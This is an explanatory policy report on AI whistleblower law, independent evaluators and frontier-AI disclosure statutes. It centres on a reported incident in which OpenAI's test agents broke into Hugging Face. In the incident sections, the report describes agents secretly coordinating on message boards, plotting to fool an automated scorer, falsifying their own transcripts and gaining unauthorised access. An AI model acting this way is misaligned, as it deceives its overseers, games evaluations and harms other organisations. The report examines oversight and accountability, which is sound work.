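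The firings may discourage others from speaking out, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. Dwyer told the New York council that OpenAI has strong policies against retaliation, but that she had not been involved in the decision. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI on October 29 what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising concerns. They gave the company until November 13 to answer.

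### Whistleblower protections compared

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers. A 2019 European Union directive protects whistleblowers, and since August 2026 it has also covered reports of AI Act breaches. Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would create the first U.S. federal protections specifically for AI workers.

| | SB 53 | EU law | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
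|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through their work | Current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the state's frontier AI law | Breaches of the AI Act and of EU law in certain other areas | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
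| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or a manager or colleague with power to deal with the problem | The employer or a public authority, and the public in limited circumstances | Federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress, or managers inside the company |
| Remedy | A court order against the retaliation, and legal costs if the employee wins | Reversal of the retaliation and compensation, with details left to national law | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

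SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and Anthropic copied this high threshold in its draft bill. An employee who expected a model to injure ten people would have to show that the company had also broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the standard in the federal bill and note that courts applying it to government employees have not required those employees to wait for a catastrophe.

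SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. If employees show that their report contributed to their punishment, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem. The channel partly meets the second Right to Warn principle, but the law does not protect reports to an independent expert organisation.

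In the OpenAI case, SB 53 probably covered Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and it might protect warnings they gave their managers about a catastrophic risk. It would not protect private messages to Greenblatt, who worked for neither OpenAI nor a government. The federal bill has the same limitation. If Anthropic had fired Coxon for his posts, SB 53 would have protected him even less, because he trained models rather than managing their risks, and his posts were public.

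EU law is the only one of the three that expressly protects some disclosures to the public. Whistleblowers may go public if they reasonably believe the danger is imminent, for example, or if the authorities have not acted on their report in time. The disclosure must still concern a breach of the law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so neglecting a danger can itself be a breach. A researcher fired by an American company in San Francisco would probably find it hard to use these protections.

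The federal bill has been before Congress since May 2025. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and its status in December is unconfirmed. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on December 1 that lawmakers were still trying to add other measures to that bill, so the amendment might still have had a chance. If neither version becomes law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the protections in the next one.

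New York City is considering paying whistleblowers as well as protecting them. Under a proposal from council speaker Julie Menin, they would receive part of any fine that resulted from their report. This could help people who risk losing valuable equity, although the fine would have to be very large for a share of it to replace the nearly $2 million that Kokotajlo put at risk.

### What an insider's testimony can establish

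Insiders are most convincing when they describe an event that someone else can check. In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, wrote in a letter to Altman that Microsoft first denied this, then changed its answer after a former OpenAI employee reported the test. Microsoft could check what it had done, so nobody had to trust the employee's opinion of AI.

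Employees can also show that a company knew about a problem. In their October letter, the House Democrats cited a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. If internal messages confirm this, OpenAI cannot reasonably claim that nobody foresaw the danger. The warning would not prove that better monitoring would have prevented the attack. OpenAI has since said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead, which makes prevention more plausible. But the company built those monitors after the attack, when it knew much more about what to look for.

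It is harder to establish that a company was careless. Some OpenAI employees thought the company had rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a May 2024 release date. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The two sides may have been describing the same week of testing but disagreeing about how much was enough. Knowing which tests OpenAI had planned, shortened or skipped would help settle the question.

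Forecasts are harder still. A researcher who has watched models improve for three years knows things that most people don't, but nobody has observed a system of the kind Coxon fears. Giving up money or a career is good evidence that a person is sincere, but sincere experts can be wrong. People who resign in protest are probably more worried than their colleagues, while those who stay have a financial reason to think the risk is acceptable. An anonymous survey of all staff would show opinion inside the companies more accurately than either group's public statements.

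If a company's employees give few public warnings, they may see little danger or they may be afraid to speak. An anonymous survey could help here too, with questions about whether employees had kept a concern to themselves and why.

In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes current and former employees who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial. A court cannot easily test the employees' prediction, but it can order OpenAI to produce its records of the alleged losses of control.

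## What do outside evaluators add to company accounts?

An employee who speaks out can describe only what they could see at work. Independent evaluators can examine a developer's models and records more systematically, but only if the developer gives them access. The developer can usually also limit what they examine and publish.

### From contract to publication

An evaluation begins with a contract in which the evaluator and the developer agree on the questions, the systems or dates the evaluator may examine, and who controls the final text. Bad news is easiest to avoid at this stage, because evaluators cannot report on questions they have agreed not to investigate.

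*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluators have tested models only through an external interface, so they could not see how a company used or monitored its models internally. In an embedded assessment, evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to that of employees who do the same kind of work. Under either arrangement, the developer can withhold a model, choose which records to share or decide which employees the evaluators may meet.

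Evaluators may run experiments on a model, attack its safeguards, read records of its past behaviour or interview staff. The developer affects the results through the time and computing power it allows. The evaluators then usually send the developer a draft. The developer can correct mistakes and remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but it can also ask for gentler wording. Some contracts require the developer's permission to publish.

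### How the Hugging Face attack became public

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and login credentials. The company had told law enforcement but did not know which AI model was responsible.

OpenAI did not know either. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity on its research systems. On July 20, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had been investigating the same incident. It had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation.

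OpenAI (2026) accepted responsibility in a public statement on July 21, saying its models had attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability they had been taking. OpenAI might eventually have discovered this without Hugging Face's announcement, but Hugging Face's evidence made it much easier.

OpenAI's account changed as the company learned more. It first called the more capable of its two models "pre-release", but on July 28 it said the model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on other services. On August 5, OpenAI staff told a security conference that agents had been using makeshift message boards since May.

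Two much longer accounts became public on August 26: OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra were METR employees, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was working under contract to METR. Their report also described the terms on which OpenAI had given them access.

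### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI originally invited the investigators for two days at the end of July. It invited them back for two days on August 5 and another two on August 15, so they spent six days on site.

The investigators agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the test's design had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators could not assess how training had produced that behaviour, whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. According to The Decoder, METR had said that a full investigation should cover root causes and proposed fixes, and might take weeks or months.

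OpenAI gave the investigators a large amount of evidence, including the agents' messages and transcripts of their written reasoning. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions in some depth. But the investigators could not search the company's systems directly or question the main model. OpenAI said it had locked the model away after the attack, so its own researchers could not use it either.

The repeat visits gave the investigators much better evidence. At first, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They took a random sample of the agents' messages, tried to trace each one to its sender, and concluded that most of the activity was missing. OpenAI ran a larger version of this check and estimated that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity. It then supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts and the coverage to just over 90%. The investigators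 learned only on this third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records, a finding that the two-day investigation OpenAI first planned would have missed.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. Wijk and colleagues paraphrased some of the rest. They could also say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and reported that it had removed nothing important beyond what they had marked in the text. This protects readers against secret censorship, but they still have to trust the investigators to judge what was important.

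### What each report contributed

The two reports agree on much of what happened, but they cover different parts of it and disagree on some important points.

| Subject | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood Research's report |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories | About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack |
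| Purpose of the attack | To find solutions to the test | Mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it |
| Underlying cause | Impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents, after training that had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour | Impossible tasks and collaboration on the message board, with the role of training outside the investigation |
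| Falsified records | No attempt that OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors saw | At least 96 transcripts contained false outputs, all apparently from small tests |
| Missed warnings | Staff saw several signs of trouble between May and early July | Outside the investigation, apart from a brief account of events before the attack |
| Remaining uncertainty | How OpenAI should improve its response to such incidents, which it was still reviewing | Whether AI tools missed or misreported evidence, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances |

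The figures for scale are compatible, because OpenAI's describe what the agents reached and METR's describe how many took part.

The more interesting disagreement is about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. They withheld these answers because they assumed the scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had not solved the task in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how to defeat this check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched such a check on, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

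An agent that steals answers makes a test score meaningless, but one that breaks into another company to learn how to deceive the examiner is more worrying, because developers rely on examining models' behaviour to control them. OpenAI's report also describes attempts to trick the scorer, so the two reports differ partly in emphasis. Neither found much evidence that agents tried to deceive OpenAI's own staff.

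The statements about falsified records are harder to reconcile. OpenAI may have meant that no agent had changed a record after the event, and Wijk and colleagues found no successful case of that either. But they found that agents could run one command while their transcript showed another. The steps for setting this up remained visible, so a careful reader could have spotted it. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had not agreed to check it, so readers had to notice the discrepancy themselves.

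OpenAI's report revealed more about the company's own mistakes than the outside investigation did. By late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using a message board and getting internet access they were not supposed to have. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on duty decided not to stop the test. In early July, the agents' activity knocked an internal service offline. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed testing on July 7, the day before the main events began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these failures. The outside investigation alone would not have informed the public about them, but OpenAI is the only source for this part of the story.

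Reading the reports together can fill other gaps. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues did not reproduce them in full, but reported that OpenAI had told each agent to exploit only one specified weakness and had warned it that other approaches would fail. This makes it harder to blame the attack on vague instructions.

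The investigation's biggest weakness was that the investigators could not read most of the evidence themselves. Many transcripts were far too long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search and summarise them. It made mistakes that the investigators were slow to notice, and its summaries tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they described. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but could not rule this out. The central findings about the message board are fairly secure because the investigators could check them directly against the messages, but their conclusions about how often agents tried to deceive humans are less secure.

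### The UK AI Security Institute

METR is a non-profit, while the UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government. Because the institute is publicly funded, a developer that dislikes its findings cannot cut its budget. But no British law requires developers to give it unreleased models, so, like METR, it depends on their cooperation for early access.

The institute publishes research that both companies and independent investigators use. In its July 21 statement, OpenAI reproduced one of the institute's charts comparing models in long simulated cyberattacks, and cited the institute's evaluation as evidence that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to carry out complex operations. OpenAI's technical report links to the institute's work on models that cheat in tests. Wijk and colleagues link to one of the institute's incident reports when they mention that other companies'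 agents have also set up improvised message boards.

Such tests can show that a model is capable of a serious attack, but they could not have revealed that OpenAI's agents had been passing messages on its internal systems since May, because the evidence was in OpenAI's records. A government tester would need embedded access or a legal right to those records to discover this.

A public institute also faces different pressures, because its government may want to attract AI companies or control when a security weakness becomes public, as in the Medicare case. It is therefore a useful addition to private evaluators but not a full substitute, particularly while both need permission from the same companies.

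### Four levels of disclosure

Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of public disclosure for an embedded assessment. At the lowest level, the public does not even learn that an assessment took place. The developer still benefits because it can fix what the evaluators find, and its staff may speak more freely. Everyone else benefits only if the developer acts on the findings.

At the next level, the developer or evaluator announces only that an assessment happened. Regulators and journalists then know whom to ask about it. The developer probably benefits most, because it can advertise its openness even though the public cannot tell whether the evaluators found serious problems.

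A summary report is more useful to voters and lawmakers, who mostly need to know what the evaluators concluded and how confident they were. But its readers have to take the conclusion on trust. A detailed report also gives the evidence and methods, so other researchers can look for mistakes and rival developers can check their own systems for the same problem. However, it carries the greatest risk of revealing secrets. The METR and Redwood Research report was detailed enough for outsiders to see how its account of the falsified records differed from OpenAI's, which a short summary might not have allowed.

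Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information on narrow grounds, but the evaluators would keep control of the text and say whether any removal affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish its response, including which recommendations it planned to adopt.

These arrangements could fail if a developer ended an assessment before the report was ready. An exit clause sets out when either side may leave and what each may say afterwards. A strong clause would let the evaluators announce that they had stopped early and explain why, without revealing confidential details, and publish what they had already found. Such a clause would have been useful in METR's earlier study of four developers, because any of them could have withdrawn unnoticed.

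A strong exit clause could make some developers reluctant to sign, because announcing the end of an assessment could look like an accusation even when the reason was innocent, such as illness or a lack of money. Letting both sides publish their reasons would reduce this problem. Without an exit clause, an evaluator's silence could mean that the work is continuing, that it found nothing or that the company ended it.

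### Did contracts follow the September pledges?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators. On September 12, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies have since made agreements, but Anthropic's agreement with METR comes much closer to the promise.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced a partnership with Accenture, a large consulting company, to test Anthropic's models and safeguards. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company had begun giving the AI evaluator METR employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. METR can publish without Anthropic's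 approval, although the company may remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and certain details of model design.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, describes three levels of access for Anthropic's outside evaluators. METR was the only organisation at the highest level at the time. Evaluators at the middle level may publish without permission but see less than METR. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

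OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16, about nine weeks after Altman's promise. The table's descriptions of the four assessments come from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Reported limits |
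|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months on site. OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to and may withhold information for security, technical or commercial reasons |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It works mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. Its access terms are vague |
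| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed for such assessments |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site, with access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought only two of them could talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. This is a serious limit, because a worried employee may not want the company to know they asked to talk, especially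 after the October firings.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said evaluators could ask to speak to other employees and would have access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A company can reasonably start with short trials, especially when a leak could expose valuable research. But Anthropic's agreement suggests that broader access is practical, and OpenAI's current terms are not what most people would call "employee-like".

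Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. He noted that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September, but did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. The programme probably satisfies the accord, which calls for independent assessment but not for employee-like access.

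### Payment, access and staff ties

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but its analysis used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. The credits were not income, though the investigators needed them to get through the transcripts in time. OpenAI also raised the limit on how quickly they could use its models to ten times the original level. The company was generous, but it could have given less if it had disliked the direction of the work.

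Anthropic's partnership with Accenture involves larger sums. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, which gives it a reason to avoid damaging confidence in the technology. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Developers could pay into a shared fund, with a body independent of them choosing the evaluators, so that an evaluator could criticise a developer without losing a client.

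Dependence on access may threaten an evaluator's independence more than payment does. To their credit, Wijk and colleagues disclose that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but an evaluator who depends on future invitations has a reason to choose the milder of two defensible wordings.

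Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison leaves out that a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot ask its regulator to leave. Until evaluators have similar rights, contracts can provide some protection. Charnock and colleagues would have developers give evaluators any information they request or give them a specific reason for refusing. They also want evaluators to take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and eventually to government.

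Few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those people have worked for developers or might want to. An evaluator who hopes for a job at OpenAI may be reluctant to embarrass it. Anthropic says evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they examine nor depend on it. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which make people wait before taking certain work. Such rules make evaluators more independent, but very strict ones would exclude many qualified people. Publishing each evaluator's past employment and financial interests would let readers judge the remaining ties.

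Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an evaluation team, which seems harder to justify than a security check. A company should be able to reject someone who might steal its secrets, but not someone who has criticised it. Mother Jones has a conflict of interest because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but its article relies largely on terms that OpenAI and the evaluators published.

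Evaluators also need legal protection, which Charnock and colleagues include among the terms that contracts should settle in advance. The developer could promise not to sue evaluators for publishing findings within the agreed rules or for reporting a serious danger to a regulator. California's SB 53 would not protect outside evaluators, because it covers only employees.

People who test a public model without a contract face a greater risk of legal action or of losing their accounts. Their work may break the company's terms of use, and trying to get round its safeguards can look like an attack. A "safe harbour" would protect them from legal action if they acted in good faith, avoided harming users or taking private data, and gave the company a reasonable time to fix a problem before publishing it. The company could also promise not to close their accounts. It could still act against anyone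 who used testing as an excuse for theft or sabotage.

Technical barriers can obstruct honest investigators as well. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on its systems, commercial AI models refused to process the evidence because their safeguards could not distinguish the victim from an attacker, so it used a freely downloadable Chinese model, GLM-5.2. METR had similar trouble until OpenAI turned off the relevant filters. Developers could avoid such delays by approving trusted investigators before an incident. However, a safe harbour would not have exposed the message boards inside OpenAI, because outsiders could not have tested for them unless OpenAI gave them access.

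## What must companies disclose by law, and does the public see it?

Frontier developers can refuse to sign a contract with an evaluator, but laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require them to disclose information about risk. The most revealing information goes to officials, and the state laws exempt it from public-records requests.

### From the California Report to SB 53

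Governor Gavin Newsom requested the California Report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. In it, Bommasani and colleagues offered eight principles for future laws, based on the idea of "trust but verify", without arguing for any particular bill. They thought companies should publish information about their systems to a standard that policymakers set, and someone independent should check the companies' safety claims. They also thought the public knew too little about subjects including how companies acquire data, keep models safe and secure, and test them before release, and what effects the models have afterwards.

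They also recommended legal protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harm from models already in use, since even a perfect safety policy would not prevent every bad outcome. These duties would apply only above certain thresholds, such as an amount of computing power. They said the state should be able to revise the thresholds as the technology changed.

Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law adopts key elements of the report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* also describes the law as an attempt to put the report's recommendations into practice, but calls it a weaker sequel to SB 1047.

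The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does much more to make companies publish information than to have anyone check it. A large developer must describe its approach to using outside evaluators and say how far they were involved in assessing each new model, but it could truthfully answer that they were not involved at all. The law also contains no safe harbour for evaluators.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

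### The laws compared

The three state laws share most of their wording. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text closely follows SB 53 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). In Europe, the AI Act sets the legal duties, and a Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the act.

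| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds | Developers that put general-purpose models on the EU market, with stricter duties for the most powerful, normally those above 10^25 operations |
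| Published | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments | The same, plus a list of registered developers | The same as New York, plus a redacted audit report every year | A summary of training data. Under the code, also summaries of frameworks and model reports where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| For officials only | Incident reports, and summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same | The same | Incident reports, and full frameworks and model reports |
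| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life or safety is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and anything another law protects | The same | The same | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
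| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with audits and some other duties a year later | August 2, 2025, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 |

The Illinois thresholds come from an earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the start dates come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

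The state penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies they cover. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that just meets the $500 million threshold, and much less for the largest developers. The EU could fine a company with annual revenue of €10 billion up to €300 million. All three states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

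The state rules on redaction depend heavily on companies' honesty. The developer makes the first decision about what to remove. Redwood Research's proposal would require independent approval of that decision, but the state laws do not. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. In Illinois, the auditor can see the originals, but Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* guarantees state officials only a redacted copy of the audit report.

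The Illinois auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer pays for the audit but cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's disclosure rules and its own safety framework, but not whether the framework is adequate. For example, a developer whose framework says that it "may consider" pausing development could pass without ever considering a pause.

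### One incident under all four laws

Suppose that on March 1, 2028, when all four laws should be in force, a large developer is testing an AI agent that only its staff can use. The agent leaves its test environment, enters a freight company's computer systems and copies passwords and business records. Nobody is hurt, and repairs cost $2 million. On March 10, the developer discovers what happened.

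The developer probably would not have to report this in the three states, because their laws require reports only of a narrowly defined "critical safety incident". Losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but $2 million in repairs is far below the $1 billion threshold that SB 53 and the other two states' laws set.

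The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If the agent had falsified its logs to hide its escape, the developer might have had to report the incident.

The EU AI Act's duties mainly concern models on the EU market, so a prototype used only inside an American company may fall outside them. If the agent runs on a version of a model already on sale in Europe, the developer must report a "serious incident", which can include serious harm to property. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether $2 million of damage qualifies. For serious cybersecurity breaches, the code sets a five-day deadline, starting when the company learns that its model was involved.

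| Law | If the agent did not deceive the developer | If the agent falsified its logs and this showed a greater risk of catastrophe | What the public might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No incident report | Report to the state's Office of Emergency Services by March 25 | Anonymous, combined figures in a state report in January 2029 |
| RAISE Act | No incident report | Report to an office in the Department of Financial Services by March 13 | The same |
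| SB 315 | No incident report | Report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general by March 13 | The same, and perhaps a passage in a redacted audit report |
| AI Act and code | Report to EU officials by March 15 if the law covers the model and the breach is serious enough | The same | No public notice required |

Even in the worst version of this case, the public might wait ten months for a figure that does not name the company. The state reports go to lawmakers and the governor, and the three laws do not expressly require the agencies to publish them. The developer's confidential summary of risks from internal use might also mention the escape, but the public has no right to see it.

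None of the three state laws requires the developer to tell the freight company about the intrusion. The company would have to discover it independently, hear from the developer voluntarily, or be notified under another law, such as one on stolen personal data. It could then announce the attack, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, and report it to the state, because all three laws let members of the public report critical safety incidents. Officials must review reports from developers, but they only "may" review those from the public.

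Encouraging frank reporting and protecting unrepaired systems are fair reasons to delay publication and redact details, but not to permanently hide which company was responsible. New York could still do better, since New York's office may adopt further publication requirements, including requirements to publish information after a critical safety incident.

The Medicare breach resembles the simple version of the invented case. Nobody appears to have been physically harmed, so a law like SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report it. It is less clear whether such a law would have required a report of the Hugging Face attack. Some agents falsified records during a test of hacking rather than deception, but OpenAI could argue that this did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

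### What companies and governments have released so far

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report with a new model, and a system card can serve as that report, so some system cards that look voluntary may be compulsory. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview is probably an example. The law treats a model as deployed once a third party can use it for something other than developing or evaluating it, and the defensive security work by Anthropic's selected partners seems to qualify. The law required only summaries, so Anthropic published much more than it had to. It did not have to publish anything during the weeks of internal use before the announcement.

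It is harder to say whether SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a separate report for GPT-5.4 Pro, which it released without its own system card. The law requires a report on a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, but leaves developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial. OpenAI could argue that its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking was enough. A critic could reply that the rule should cover a version with greater dangerous capabilities.

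Information about internal use is even harder for outsiders to judge. Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies which details of internal deployment a company must disclose. The code requires a description of how a model "has been used and is expected to be used", including in developing other models. A company could meet that requirement with a page of figures or a single sentence.

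California's first yearly incident report is due on January 1, 2027, the day the New York and Illinois laws take effect. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. The California report may contain very little because few events meet the definition of an incident. A low number would therefore not mean that AI agents had stayed inside their test environments.

Enforcement has also only just begun. Under the three laws, only the state attorneys general can sue for most penalties, so neither the freight company nor a worried citizen could seek them. The California attorney general's complaint against OpenAI has not yet gone to trial. In Europe, the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Blankvoort and colleagues found training-data summaries missing that March, before companies could be fined, so their findings do not show whether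 fines work.

### The FRONTIER Act and preemption

The FRONTIER Act would create national disclosure duties. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 and has promoted it with Democratic Representative Lori Trahan. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee as of September. Like the federal whistleblower bill, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by January 3, 2027.

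The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a critical safety incident much more broadly than the state laws do. Loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt, and so does unauthorised access to model weights. The freight-company case would therefore probably qualify. Many smaller escapes might qualify too, which could leave officials with more reports than they can handle unless they set sensible rules for sorting them.

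The bill would also require more verification. It would cover "large" developers, defined as those that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. These companies would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they followed it. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also face an assessment of whether their safeguards were adequate.

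Organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would carry out those assessments, judging whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This is far more demanding than checking that a company followed its own rules, and it may be impossible to do precisely because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. An organisation could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This gives assessors a reason to be strict, whereas an auditor who is too lenient under the other laws mainly risks its reputation.

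Federal law could also remove state duties. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99–1 in 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws, and that the White House asked Congress again in March 2026 to override state laws that "impose undue burdens". In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, which also covered subjects such as workforce development and AI literacy. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws.

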